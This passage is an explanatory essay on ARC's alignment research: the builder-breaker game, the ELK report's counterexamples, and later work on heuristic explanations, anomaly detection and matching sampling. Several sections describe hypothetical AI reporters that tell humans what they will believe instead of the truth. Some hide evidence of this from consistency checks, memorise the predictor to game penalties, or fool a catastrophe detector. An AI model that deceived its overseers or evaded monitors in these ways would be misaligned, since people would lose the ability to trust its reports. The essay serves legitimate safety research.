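Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by their worst case. A theorist might suspect that an algorithm will run slowly on a graph (a network of points connected by lines) with two dense clusters joined by only two lines. The theorist explains what would go wrong and then looks for a fix, much as the breaker and builder do. But the theorist could list every point and line in the graph, and nobody can describe a whole world that completely. Christiano grants that this gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. He considers the difference mostly one of degree, because theorists rarely need to write out the full graph and players can specify the important parts of a failure story exactly.

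Early cryptography is closer to the builder-breaker game, because its researchers also lacked exact definitions. Christiano says they worked by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually led to formal definitions like semantic security, which roughly requires that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. The idea of a "plausible failure story" may also become more precise, but alignment research has stayed informal for longer than most of theoretical computer science does. Christiano attributes this partly to the small number of people who work on alignment in his way, and partly to an academic distaste for problems that are hard to formalise.

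The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano why cryptography didn't make him much more pessimistic, as it had Dai. Cryptographers can prove that a system is secure, but only under assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. For instance, a proof might cover an attacker who reads every message, but not one who measures how long the computer takes to reply. Christiano agreed that such gaps are common. He expected that someone with his background in theory could look at almost any practical system with a security proof and soon describe an attack the proof didn't rule out. SSH is a standard tool for logging in to remote computers, and he guessed that people already knew of an important gap between a published proof for it and the software in use.

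He drew a milder lesson than Dai did. In his experience, theorists can usually foresee the attacks, and systems remain vulnerable because people don't care enough about security to fix them. He also wasn't sure the comparison with cryptography holds, since cryptographers defend against existing enemies, while alignment researchers mostly try to avoid creating one. He still wouldn't rely on a proof alone. Before using a strategy whose failure would be catastrophic, he would want to know what happens if its assumptions are false. He would also want engineers to make the training as bad as they could while still meeting the conditions the safety argument requires, and then test the result.

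The closest relative is counterexample-guided program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that works on every input. A commenter explained the general method in terms of two unknowns. The aim is to find some x such that a condition P(x, y) holds for every y:

1. Choose a candidate x and start with an empty list of counterexamples.
2. Look for a y for which P(x, y) is false. If there is none, stop. Otherwise, add y to the list.
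3. Find a new x that satisfies P(x, y) for every y on the list, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose we want the smallest number divisible by every whole number from 1 to 6. We start by guessing 1 and keep a list of divisors that our guesses fail. The first guess isn't divisible by 2, so we put 2 on the list and guess 2, the smallest number divisible by everything listed. That isn't divisible by 3, so we list 3 and guess 6. Since 6 isn't divisible by 4, we list 4 and guess 12. Since 12 isn't divisible by 5, we list 5 and guess 60, which is divisible by every number from 1 to 6. The list never contained more than four numbers, and no step required solving the whole problem at once.

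In the alignment game, x is a strategy, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that the strategy is safe in that world. Unlike in the number problem, where one can check all six divisors and know that no counterexample remains, the players cannot be sure when to stop, because a human breaker who finds nothing may have run out of ideas. The players also have no mechanical test for whether a strategy is safe in a given world, so they may add a false counterexample to the list and reject good strategies because of it.

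### Replacing the worst case with probabilities

Abram Demski keeps the two players in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* but drops the requirement that a strategy survive every plausible case. The builder may instead argue that a strategy will probably work, but must state the assumptions behind the argument and how likely they are. The breaker can attack an assumption by describing a plausible case where it is false, or attack the reasoning by describing a case where all the assumptions hold and the outcome is still bad.

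In Demski's example, a builder assumes that at least one of several coin flips will come up heads, and the breaker answers that they might all come up tails. With 10 fair coins, the probability of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With billions of coins, the builder can ignore that possibility. But the breaker's example may be one of many similar ones, and Demski would have the players consider the probability of the whole group.

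Demski also suggests a way to measure how much a plan depends on its assumptions. Suppose a builder has three assumptions and three separate arguments for safety, each using a different pair of them. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, so the plan has a safety margin of one. He warns that people could inflate this number by counting weak arguments.

In the probabilistic game, players don't reject a promising strategy because of one far-fetched story. They also have a reason to run experiments, since measuring how often something happens can settle a dispute about an assumption. But the game is harder to play than the original, where the breaker needs only one plausible story and nobody has to agree on its probability. Nobody knows how often gradient descent would produce a human simulator in a model far more capable than today's, and a player who has to estimate this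 must make the kind of forecast that Christiano hoped to avoid.

The commenter TurnTrout thought that even this version encourages bad habits. In his experience, players assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring only a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. His example is an AI that first learns by prediction and imitation, and then receives a reward whenever it approaches a diamond. The breaker says that the AI might come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. TurnTrout complained that people then conclude that simple reward training won't work, when they could ask which training conditions would make the AI care about diamonds and which would make it care about the reward process. He believed that experiments could already reduce much of this uncertainty.

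Demski replied that the rules allow the builder to make this argument and to test an assumption as the next move. TurnTrout conceded that he was criticising the game as people usually play it rather than the ideal version. They still disagreed about how much a test could settle. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments because he doesn't see how to apply results from present systems to highly capable ones with much confidence. He compared applying them this way to guessing what lies beyond the next hill by looking only at the near side.

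## The search in the ELK report, round by round

In the baseline round, people supply every label, so a reporter that imitates people (a "human simulator") could match them all. In the next rounds, the builder looks for labels that the human simulator would get wrong. After three failures, the builder accepts that better labels may not be enough and tries to penalise the human simulator for how it works rather than for what it answers.

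### Labels from the person who set the trap

Christiano and colleagues first have the builder put a trusted person in charge of the vault. This operator tries to fool the people watching, then labels what actually happened. An operator who has hacked the camera knows that the picture is false, so the labels are right even when every observer is wrong.

Suppose the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person might think of. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer sees the same video and the same actions but happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer is penalized for giving the wrong answer, while the direct translator answers correctly if the predictor detected the exploit.

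The breaker replies with a human simulator that does more inference. The observer missed the operator's idea but would have understood it once someone explained it, because both people use the same Bayes net. A reporter could work through that net more thoroughly than any person, check all 100 vulnerabilities and find number 9. Perfect inference would take far too long, but the reporter only has to do inference as well as the predictor does. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video despite the hack, it must have inferred what the hack does, and a reporter that uses enough computation can presumably do the same. If the predictor misses the hack, the direct translator gets the scene wrong too. The operator's labels therefore don't favour the direct translator over the human simulator, or the reverse.

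The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI exploits something that no human knows. The breaker's example is an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a physical effect in its transistors, under conditions that look harmless. The human net has no node for this effect, so diligence doesn't help. A human operator who carried out the same attack would probably do so by accident, and would be as surprised as the observer. A reporter that has learned to predict the operator's answers would still say that the diamond is safe.

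### Teaching people what the AI knows

The builder's next idea is to teach people about the transistors. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their understanding of the world, from running experiments to reading a book, and AI assistants might do much of this faster. An operator who has learned about the effect can stage an attack that uses it and label the result correctly. A reporter restricted to the old human net gets that example wrong.

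The assistants might be dangerous. Debate, iterated amplification and similar proposals try to prevent this by training assistants only on tasks that divide into pieces small enough for people to check. Nobody knows whether these proposals would work, but the breaker assumes they would, because Christiano thinks the most severe difficulties remain even then. A counterexample that still holds under this assumption applies to the whole family of proposals.

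The breaker can object to a proposal if it would leave a safe AI unable to compete with an unaligned one. Christiano and colleagues start from an "unaligned benchmark", the model that developers would train if they ignored the problem of honesty. A solution to ELK must take about as much computation to train as this benchmark, run in a similar time and do the original job about as well.

The breaker then supposes that gradient descent acquires some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than science does. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve a model's predictions, while science makes changes that people understand, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally efficient. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does might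 take far more computation.

As a hypothetical example, if explaining a piece of knowledge takes 50 times as much compute as acquiring it by gradient descent, and the builder may use 10% more compute than the benchmark, the assistants can pass on only 0.2% of what the predictor has learned. The bad reporter reasons as well as it can in the best human net achievable with that extra compute. Neither the people nor their assistants can catch it in a mistake during training, but it may miss any tampering that depends on the other 99.8%.

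### Adopting the AI's model of the world

If gradient descent is so good at understanding the world, perhaps people could use its results directly. Imitative generalisation, the proposal that Christiano attacked with his story about simulated atoms, would let them do this in three steps:

1. Define the set of changes that people could make to their Bayes net.
2. Train a model to predict how a person with AI assistants would forecast the video after making any given change.
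3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

A person then uses the improved net to operate the vault and label the scenes. The search can use as much computation as the benchmark's training would have used, so the builder hopes the human net will eventually contain as much useful knowledge as the predictor's. A reporter limited to what people could have learned by science would then get some of the labels wrong.

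The builder also needs the search to preserve the meaning of certain nodes, such as "diamond" and "robber", even if it adds detail about transistors, for instance. The breaker answers, as Christiano did in that story, that the net with the best forecasts may have no such nodes. It might also keep a node called "diamond" but use it for something else, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopt this net may be unable to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

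Friedl and colleagues give two examples that help explain why better labels stop working here. In the first, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope. In the second, a drone sends a person all its laser measurements of the objects around it, so the person has the same data as the drone but can't read it. The operator strategy is like the telescope, because it gives the labeller information that the observer lacked. By the end of the third round, people have the predictor's knowledge in front of them but, like the person receiving the drone's data, don't know what it refers to.

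### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues think the builder can still make progress, because understanding a model one already has may be easier than discovering it. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and hand us the code, along with a computer to run it and a program that turns the output into video. Working out the rules of the simulation ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch themselves walk around on the screen and look for the parts of the computation responsible. The true match between those parts and everyday objects might be obviously right once somebody found it, and the work might take only a few years.

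If people could recognise the true match, the builder might turn that ability into a loss function for the reporter. But Christiano and colleagues want a description of how people would recognise it that works for every net the breaker might propose, and they don't have one yet. If the builder instead searches for any translation that fits the labelled scenes, they may find the human simulator again.

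The ELK report calls this remaining problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world, such as diamonds and robbers, or atoms. In ontology identification, the predictor forecasts by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main difficulty is finding the correspondence. The three rounds lead to this problem by removing other difficulties one at a time. After the breaker has granted perfect labels, honest assistants and possession of the predictor's model, people still can't find the diamond in that model.

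The simplest mismatch is one of scale, where the AI models the world as atoms and people think in terms of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues use this case in examples but don't think it is very likely. If it did occur, people might be able to handle it unusually well through science, because they could trace how the small parts make up the familiar large ones. The AI could also work at a larger scale than people do, for example by forecasting the distant future from principles of sociology that never mention what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's reasoning contains nothing that people would recognise as an abstraction. In 2021 they could find some familiar structures inside large language models, but there was much they couldn't interpret. They thought these models might still mostly use human concepts that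 nobody had located yet.

Even a full solution to ontology identification would not solve ELK, because the predictor might also contain a learned optimiser, a part that does some learning or planning of its own. For example, the predictor might train a small special-purpose model to simulate the objects in one particular scene. That model would have its own latent knowledge, and the reporter would have to solve a second ELK problem inside the first to extract it. Christiano and colleagues have only rough ideas for this case, and can't say whether ontology identification makes up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They also say that researchers at MIRI were interested in ontology identification long before Christiano's group was.

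### Penalising complexity

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues leaves the builder free to favour one of two reporters with identical answers. Each of the following strategies tries to do so by adding a penalty to the reporter's loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. With perfect labels, both reporters have zero loss on the answers, so the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total loss, however small λ is.

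The builder first penalises the reporter's complexity, for instance by adding up the squares of its parameters. A human simulator has to contain the whole human Bayes net, including the relations between concepts, and a method of inference. A direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The builder can increase this advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator then needs very few definitions, while the simulator still needs most of the human model.

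The breaker makes the predictor bigger. The size of the human simulator depends on the human's net and stays the same, but the translator's definitions may get longer as the predictor's concepts become more remote from human ones. To count the people in a room, the translator needs a definition of a person. That definition might be fairly short in terms of solid objects, but it gets progressively longer if the predictor reasons about molecules, atoms, or the fields that physicists use to describe particles. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, and the penalty starts to favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they expect that other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

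The simulator may need fewer resources than this comparison assumes. A predictor that forecasts what people do must already contain a model of people, and the reporter might reuse it. Christiano had earlier treated such reuse as the main example of the problem. In the ELK report, he and his co-authors concentrate on reporters that build their own model of people, because a strategy that only prevented reuse would not rule those out.

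### Penalising computation time

The builder then penalises the time a reporter takes to answer. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator only has to look it up, while the human simulator has to run inference on the human net to answer even one question.

As the predictor grows, this penalty can switch from favoring the direct translator to favoring the human simulator. Suppose the human simulator always takes 1 million steps, while the direct translator takes one step per node it reads and must read one in every thousand of the predictor's nodes.

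| Nodes in the predictor's net | Human simulator | Direct translator | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million steps | 100,000 steps | Direct translator |
| 1 billion | 1 million steps | 1 million steps | Tie |
| 10 billion | 1 million steps | 10 million steps | Human simulator |
| 10 trillion | 1 million steps | 10 billion steps | Human simulator |

The builder can't fix this by raising λ, which multiplies both penalties by the same amount. Experiments could also mislead the builder, because every test on a predictor with fewer than 1 billion nodes would produce an honest reporter. The strategy would fail only on the larger models that people have most reason to worry about.

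The computation the simulator needs can grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the translator's. In the Game of Life example, the translator has to match every cell in the pattern that makes up an object, so its work doubles if the pattern has twice as many cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that people in that world would see larger objects in correspondingly less detail, so the work of simulating their reasoning increases by less. For large enough objects, the simulator again needs less computation than the translator.

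But the builder already has a possible reply from the operator round. There the human simulator had to do its best inference to match the operator's labels, and inference can be extremely hard. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to do its inference from scratch. If the training scenes were so demanding that the simulator needed one step for every 100 of the predictor's nodes, the translator would need a tenth as much computation as the simulator at every size.

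The breaker needs the training scenes to be easier than that. Some inference problems are certainly too hard for the simulator, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, but the predictor may not be able to solve those either, in which case the translator has no advantage. The builder has to find scenes that are hard for the simulator, which uses the human net, but easy for the translator, which looks up the answer. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such scenes exist, and they find this counterexample less discouraging than any earlier one.

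### Penalising answers that come late in the computation

The predictor computes the forecast video last. The human simulator needs the video, but a direct translator should be able to answer from variables computed earlier. The builder therefore penalises a reporter for all the computation the predictor used to produce the variables the reporter reads. The builder also has to keep the penalty on the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the original inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

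Suppose the predictor works through a ten-minute scene in order. A robber tampers with the camera in minute 2 and takes the diamond in minute 5. In minute 9, the fake screen in front of the camera rips, and people realise what has happened. The direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor reaches minute 5. The human simulator needs the rest of the video, because its answer depends on whether people will notice the theft.

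The breaker's new reporter stops as soon as it finds a convincing argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. In training, people are right about the diamond, so both kinds of argument lead to the correct answer. If the argument about people's beliefs sometimes comes earlier, the new reporter has a smaller penalty than the direct translator and still gives correct answers.

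Outside training, a cleverer robber might tamper with the camera in minute 2 so well that nobody could ever find out, and then take the diamond in minute 5 only if the theft would go unnoticed. At minute 2 it isn't clear whether the robber will steal anything, but it is clear that people will think the diamond is safe. The reporter stops at that point and outputs that the diamond is safe.

### Penalising reporters that work with any predictor

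A direct translator depends on what particular nodes in the predictor represent. For example, it might decide whether a diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th node equals its 187th. If the builder rearranged the predictor's net, the translator would give nonsense answers, but the human simulator's answers would not change, because it reads only the actions and the video.

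Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling of the report for general readers, compares the idea to testing a Chinese interpreter you suspect of making things up. You play a recording in Japanese or Klingon and see whether the interpreter is baffled, as an honest one would be, or translates it as fluently as ever.

The builder turns this into a penalty that grows with the number of predictors for which a reporter's answers look plausible to people given the predicted video. Nobody could count these predictors one by one, so the algorithm estimates how hard it is to find another simple predictor that works with the same reporter. Christiano and colleagues also give a deeper reason for the penalty. A direct translator's parameters contain information about the predictor, since they relate its nodes to familiar things. If the builder can use that information to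 shorten the predictor's description, describing both together might take little more than describing the predictor alone. A human simulator's parameters don't help describe the predictor in this way, so they would make the combined description longer.

An interpreter could cheat on the recording test by learning to recognise Chinese and pretending not to understand anything else. Similarly, the breaker's reporter memorises the intended predictor, checks a random part of the predictor it is given before each answer, and outputs nonsense if that part doesn't match. Otherwise it answers as the human simulator would. Its penalty is as small as possible because it works with exactly one predictor, and the checks take almost no time.

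The only remaining defence is that memorising the predictor takes many parameters, which would increase the complexity penalty. The breaker therefore needs a predictor with a short description but a net so large that translation takes a lot of computation. A low-level model of physics could have both, because a few laws govern a vast number of atoms, much as a few rules govern every cell in the Game of Life. But a good predictor must also describe how the world starts out, including the arrangements of atoms that make up human beings, and this description can't be short. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the strategy work, but they leave the question open.

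### Penalising inconsistent answers

So far the builder has judged each answer separately. In the final strategy of the main sequence, the builder looks for suspicious patterns across many scenes. Suppose two scenes are nearly the same, but tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions the tampering only in the obvious case is probably imitating people.

In a subtler case, suppose the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing looks wrong. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. For these plans, people still think the chance of tampering is 1%, but the predictor puts it at 49% and so predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time.

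The human simulator takes that forecast as given but explains it as a person would. A person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator divides the 50% evenly between them. It assigns almost no probability to both happening together, because either is enough to explain the picture.

| | Tampering | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if the two were independent |
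|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | Under 1% | 6% |

The simulator's answers imply that tampering and a safe diamond are negatively correlated, although nothing in the vault causes this correlation. The builder can penalise it. In other cases the correlation is positive, but the builder can tell which sign to expect by checking whether people over- or underestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe.

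This might force a bad reporter to do a lot of extra work. Police can question two suspects separately for a similar reason: each has to invent a story without knowing what the other has said. Without information about which other scenes the builder will compare, a reporter has to give consistent answers across an enormous number of them, and answering truthfully may be the easiest way to do that.

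The breaker responds with a human simulator that tries to hide the telltale pattern in its answers. It searches for groups of events where the pattern would appear, then adjusts its probabilities to weaken the pattern without changing the forecast of the video. The direction of each adjustment depends on where people's expectations are wrong. Running the whole predictor on many scenes would show this but might take more computation than honest translation, so the breaker gives the reporter a model of intermediate size.

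Suppose the human's net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 1 trillion N, and that running each takes compute proportional to its size. The reporter can run the intermediate model a million times using 2 million N of compute. A direct translator that reads a thousandth of the predictor would use 1 billion N, 500 times as much. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive, and think there could be a check that gives direct translation a large advantage.

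### Strategies with no clear counterexample

The report ends its search with three ideas that it presents as more promising but that are too unfinished for the breaker to attack properly.

One idea is to use the bad reporters to find a good one. The reporter that stops early sometimes has to look for evidence about the real diamond, so it may contain something close to a direct translator along with its shortcut. The builder would ask people, helped by AI, to score as well as they can under the same penalties, and would use imitative generalisation to search for information that helps them. If the search found a translator and some shortcuts, they could discard the shortcuts and use the translator. This requires penalties so strict that a typical bad reporter would have to contain a translator. Christiano and colleagues put the chance of achieving that below 50%.

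The builder might also make the translator shorter by leaving gaps that it fills by searching. If the predictor reasons about quarks, the translator would record that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, then search for the kind of quark arrangement that fits, instead of spelling out which arrangements are diamonds. A few facts may be enough to identify diamonds, and other things people know about them could confirm the choice. The builder would still need a way to keep the human simulator out of the search, since its answers fit those facts too.

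Christiano and colleagues are probably most excited about asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator and a human simulator both give the answer that dropped objects fall. The direct translator gives it because something inside the predictor corresponds to their falling, while the human simulator gives it because it searches for stories that people would accept. If the builder could trace these reasons through the computation, it could tell the two reporters apart even when their answers agree. The researchers concede that they can't yet say what a reason is.

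The ELK report also describes what ARC would do if someone gave it a powerful AI tomorrow. ARC would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter would have to detect each problem. This might make people much safer in practice, but it doesn't meet the worst-case standard, because every reporter could fail on the same scene.

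### Old counterexamples and new ones

Many of the bad reporters are improved versions of the original human simulator. In the operator round it reasons more carefully, in the science round it uses a better human net, and in the consistency round it also hides the evidence. Christiano and colleagues use the same idea against an older proposal for ontology identification, which matches each state of an AI's world to the state of a human's world that behaves most like it. If tampering makes state X look to a human like the harmless state Y, the best match for X is Y, which is the mistake they want to avoid.

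ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* later listed features of the two Bayes nets that make ELK especially hard, starting with arbitrarily severe ontology mismatches. Its *ELK prize results* grouped the entries from outside researchers by counterexample.

Some of the new counterexamples came from asking which other reporters would score well. Once the builder has announced a penalty, the breaker can look for the reporter that minimises it, even if it is unlike any from earlier rounds. This could lead a player to the reporter that stops early and to the one that memorises the predictor. Other counterexamples came from taking some quantity to an extreme, such as the size of the predictor or the efficiency of gradient descent compared with science. A player can learn to ask these questions but still has to think of the answers. For example, the counterexample to the penalty on late answers is convincing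 largely because it includes a robber who steals only if nobody will find out, a detail that the rules of the game would not have suggested.

The rounds make each flaw easy to check, but their order is weak evidence of how ARC found the counterexamples. ARC chose the penalties in the main sequence as simple baselines that would help explain its method. Christiano reached ontology identification by another route. He started from the fear that gradient descent would produce a capable agent with aims of its own, and considered using imitative generalisation to learn what the agent knows instead of training the agent. He then saw that people might not be able to tell from the agent's model whether its plans were dangerous.

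The case for a hard problem is stronger for labels than for penalties. All the labels come from human understanding of the world, however much AI assistants improve it, so a reporter that imitates that understanding can match them. This argument also applies to labelling strategies that nobody has proposed yet, unless people can come to understand everything the predictor knows within the budget. The counterexamples to the penalties have less in common, and several depend on test cases that Christiano and colleagues call unrealistic or unsettled. They had at first thought that the core problem was finding any loss function that favours the direct translator. By the end of the search, several of their techniques seemed able to do this in the simplest cases, and they no longer knew whether there was one fundamental difficulty or many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case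 solution exists at about 50%. In an April 2022 note quoted by Astral Codex Ten, his co-author Mark Xu wrote that nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a core obstruction.

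## How ARC turned its counterexamples into mathematical questions

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on ELK by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding clearly why the problem is hard. They achieved neither in the form they had hoped for, and in 2026 Christiano still had only a partial answer to how to identify what represents the diamond inside a model.

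ARC's unfinished idea of tracing the reasons behind a reporter's answers led to a new question, which was how to estimate the result of a computation without proving it. Christiano, Xu and their colleague Eric Neyman published a paper on this question in late 2022. ARC has worked on explanations that support such estimates ever since, and its home page presents them as the most promising approach to the ELK report's agenda.

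The new question is easier to work on. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as making sense philosophically but being hard to turn into experiments on current models.

### Estimates without proof

A heuristic argument is a way to estimate what a computation will do by reasoning about its parts and filling the gaps with unproved assumptions. The standard assumption is that two quantities are independent unless someone points out a connection between them.

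The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) includes a small example. A circuit receives three random bits, x1, x2 and x3, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and x2 and x3 are both 1. The problem is to find how often it outputs 1.

1. The bits x1 and x2 are both 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
2. The bits x2 and x3 are both 1 with the same probability, 1/4.
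3. If these two events are independent, both happen with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1. The estimate is too low because both pairs contain x2, so it counts that bit twice. Once somebody points this out, they can correct the argument by counting each bit once, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic argument can always be overturned by a new observation like this one.

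Such arguments are most useful for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these gives the catastrophe a probability of 10^-18. Someone could measure the three probabilities separately with about 3 million runs of the model, whereas observing the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18 runs.

ARC also wanted a general rule for what makes an estimator good. One candidate was that its errors should average out to zero over a family of problems, so that nobody could predict whether it would guess too high or too low. Alignment Research Center's *Research update* tested properties of this kind on two estimation problems, one about products of normally distributed variables and one about the permanent, a quantity computed from a matrix. The researchers ran into barriers even with a small and simple set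 of arguments. They gave up this formalisation and left open what should replace it. This resembled a round of the game, except that the test cases were mathematical problems and nobody had to judge whether they were plausible.

### Looking good for the usual reasons

ARC's first plan for using such explanations was mechanistic anomaly detection, which means checking whether an output looks good for the usual reasons. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* dates the idea to a group of posts in late 2022.

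In the SmartVault, the camera shows a diamond in ordinary scenes because one is in front of it. Suppose ARC had an explanation, written in some formal language, of how the predictor arrives at that picture in those scenes. If a plan puts a fake image in front of the camera, the predicted picture is the same, but the old explanation no longer accounts for it. An algorithm could therefore flag the plan without identifying which part of the predictor represents the diamond. That step, called ontology identification, defeated the builder in the rounds about labels.

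*Competing with sampling* sketches how this could work in training. A catastrophe detector C inspects each output and returns 1 if the output looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise. An anomaly detector A returns 1 if C returned 0 for an unusual reason. Developers then train the model to keep the larger of C and A low, so training still penalizes a model that fools C. The plan assumes that the model can fool C only by deliberately working out how. If the model often fooled C by accident during training, that would be a usual reason for C to return 0, and A would not flag it.

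A new reason can also be harmless, and an anomaly detector has to distinguish a forged picture from, say, a new lamp in the vault. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that nobody has turned the hope for such a detector into a well-defined conjecture, and that its author can't begin to say how the method would work. The post lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient, which ARC has mostly set aside while it tries to explain why models perform well at all.

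### Coincidences in circuits

All of this assumes that surprising behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the name "no-coincidence principle" for the general belief that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. In 2023, ARC formulated a conjecture that applies this principle to circuits, which it presents in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

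The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and it counts as surprising if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. When n = 10, 2^20 inputs, about a million, end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its bits at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. On average, about 1,024 of them would do so, and the chance that none would is about e^-1024, or less than 1 in 10^444.

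Some circuits are still surprising. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, so it never produces a hit, and anyone who looks at the circuit can see why. ARC conjectures that every surprising circuit has a reason that can be found by looking at the circuit. More exactly, it conjectures that there is a single efficient checking program, which receives a circuit and a short hint about it, such that for every surprising circuit at least one hint makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits no hint does.

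The builder must now produce one checking program, and the breaker defeats it by finding a surprising circuit for which no short hint works. Neither player can object that the circuit is implausible, since it either has the property or doesn't. To refute the conjecture, the breaker must defeat every possible checking program, though Neyman points out that a proof could do this without giving a specific circuit.

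The breaker can also win by showing that a conjecture is true for a boring reason. ARC discarded several earlier versions, mostly on these grounds.

| What would be a coincidence | Why ARC moved on |
|---|---|
| A random graph has far too many triangles | The principle is true here, but the setting is too simple to be interesting |
| A circuit with one output bit always outputs 1 | Many random circuits do this anyway, and a program can check it by trying a few inputs |
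| A circuit with 2n input bits and n output bits never outputs all zeros | Trying a few inputs no longer works, but random circuits still don't behave like random functions |

The triangle version comes from a comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle*. According to the comment, two other researchers extended the result to polygons and to permanents. These versions failed without anyone having to argue over a story about a future AI. Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, has said that ARC would also abandon the current version if random reversible circuits turned out to have the property fairly often, because a circuit having it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

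People outside ARC can work on the conjecture too. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given one extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. *refuting NCP* records attempts to refute early versions, which were later marked as not counting. A refutation of a conjecture that is still changing may defeat only its wording. ARC says it isn't committed to the current formulation and would revise it if a clever checking program made it trivial. But if the conjecture is false for a reason that bears on whether explanations exist, ARC might lose confidence that neural networks can be explained and look for another research direction.

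Nobody has settled the conjecture. An ARC researcher answering comments on the post thought that many theoretical computer scientists believe it is false. ARC also suspects that, if it is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics. Making a question precise lets people agree on what would count as an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

### Matching sampling

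Since 2025 ARC has organised its work around the matching sampling principle, the idea that for any architecture, an estimate of a network's average behaviour based on its structure should be at least as good as one based on sampling. Sampling is the obvious method: run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs.

In ARC's statement, an architecture is a design for a network, and its weights are the numbers that training fills in. For any architecture there is an estimator, and for any weights there is an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights itself. Given the explanation and a tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three conditions:

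- It takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's outputs, which is what sampling would achieve in that time.
- It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.1, for example, the estimator may take as long as 100 runs, and its squared error must be at most 1% of the variance.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely it means that the estimator may never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose a circuit has 1,024 possible inputs, and a heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The estimator then tries 100 inputs, and the circuit outputs 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 outputs as 1, keeps the estimate of 0 for the other 924 inputs, and returns 100/1,024, or about 0.1. Even if the circuit always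 outputs 1, the estimator can't use that fact without an explanation of why it is true. This is a strange way to treat an ordinary circuit, but it makes more sense for a model that might behave well whenever somebody is testing it.

ARC's first statement of the principle had the kind of flaw a breaker looks for. The explanation could contain anything, so it could include the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. Like the reporter that memorised the predictor, this solution satisfies every written condition but defeats their purpose. ARC repaired the statement by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen context, and asking for the average output in that context. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context, so it has to contain something about how the network works. The estimator only has to do well on average over contexts, because a context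 could be a program written to be as hard to analyse as possible.

So far, the principle is only that a good explanation exists. Finding one is harder, and cryptography provides a counterexample to the most natural approach, examining the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis reveals anything about it beyond its inputs and outputs. If something similar happened to a network's weights, studying them afterwards would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. In this version of the principle, an explaining algorithm runs alongside the training and may take about as much computing time, so the total would roughly double.

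### What ARC has proved about random networks

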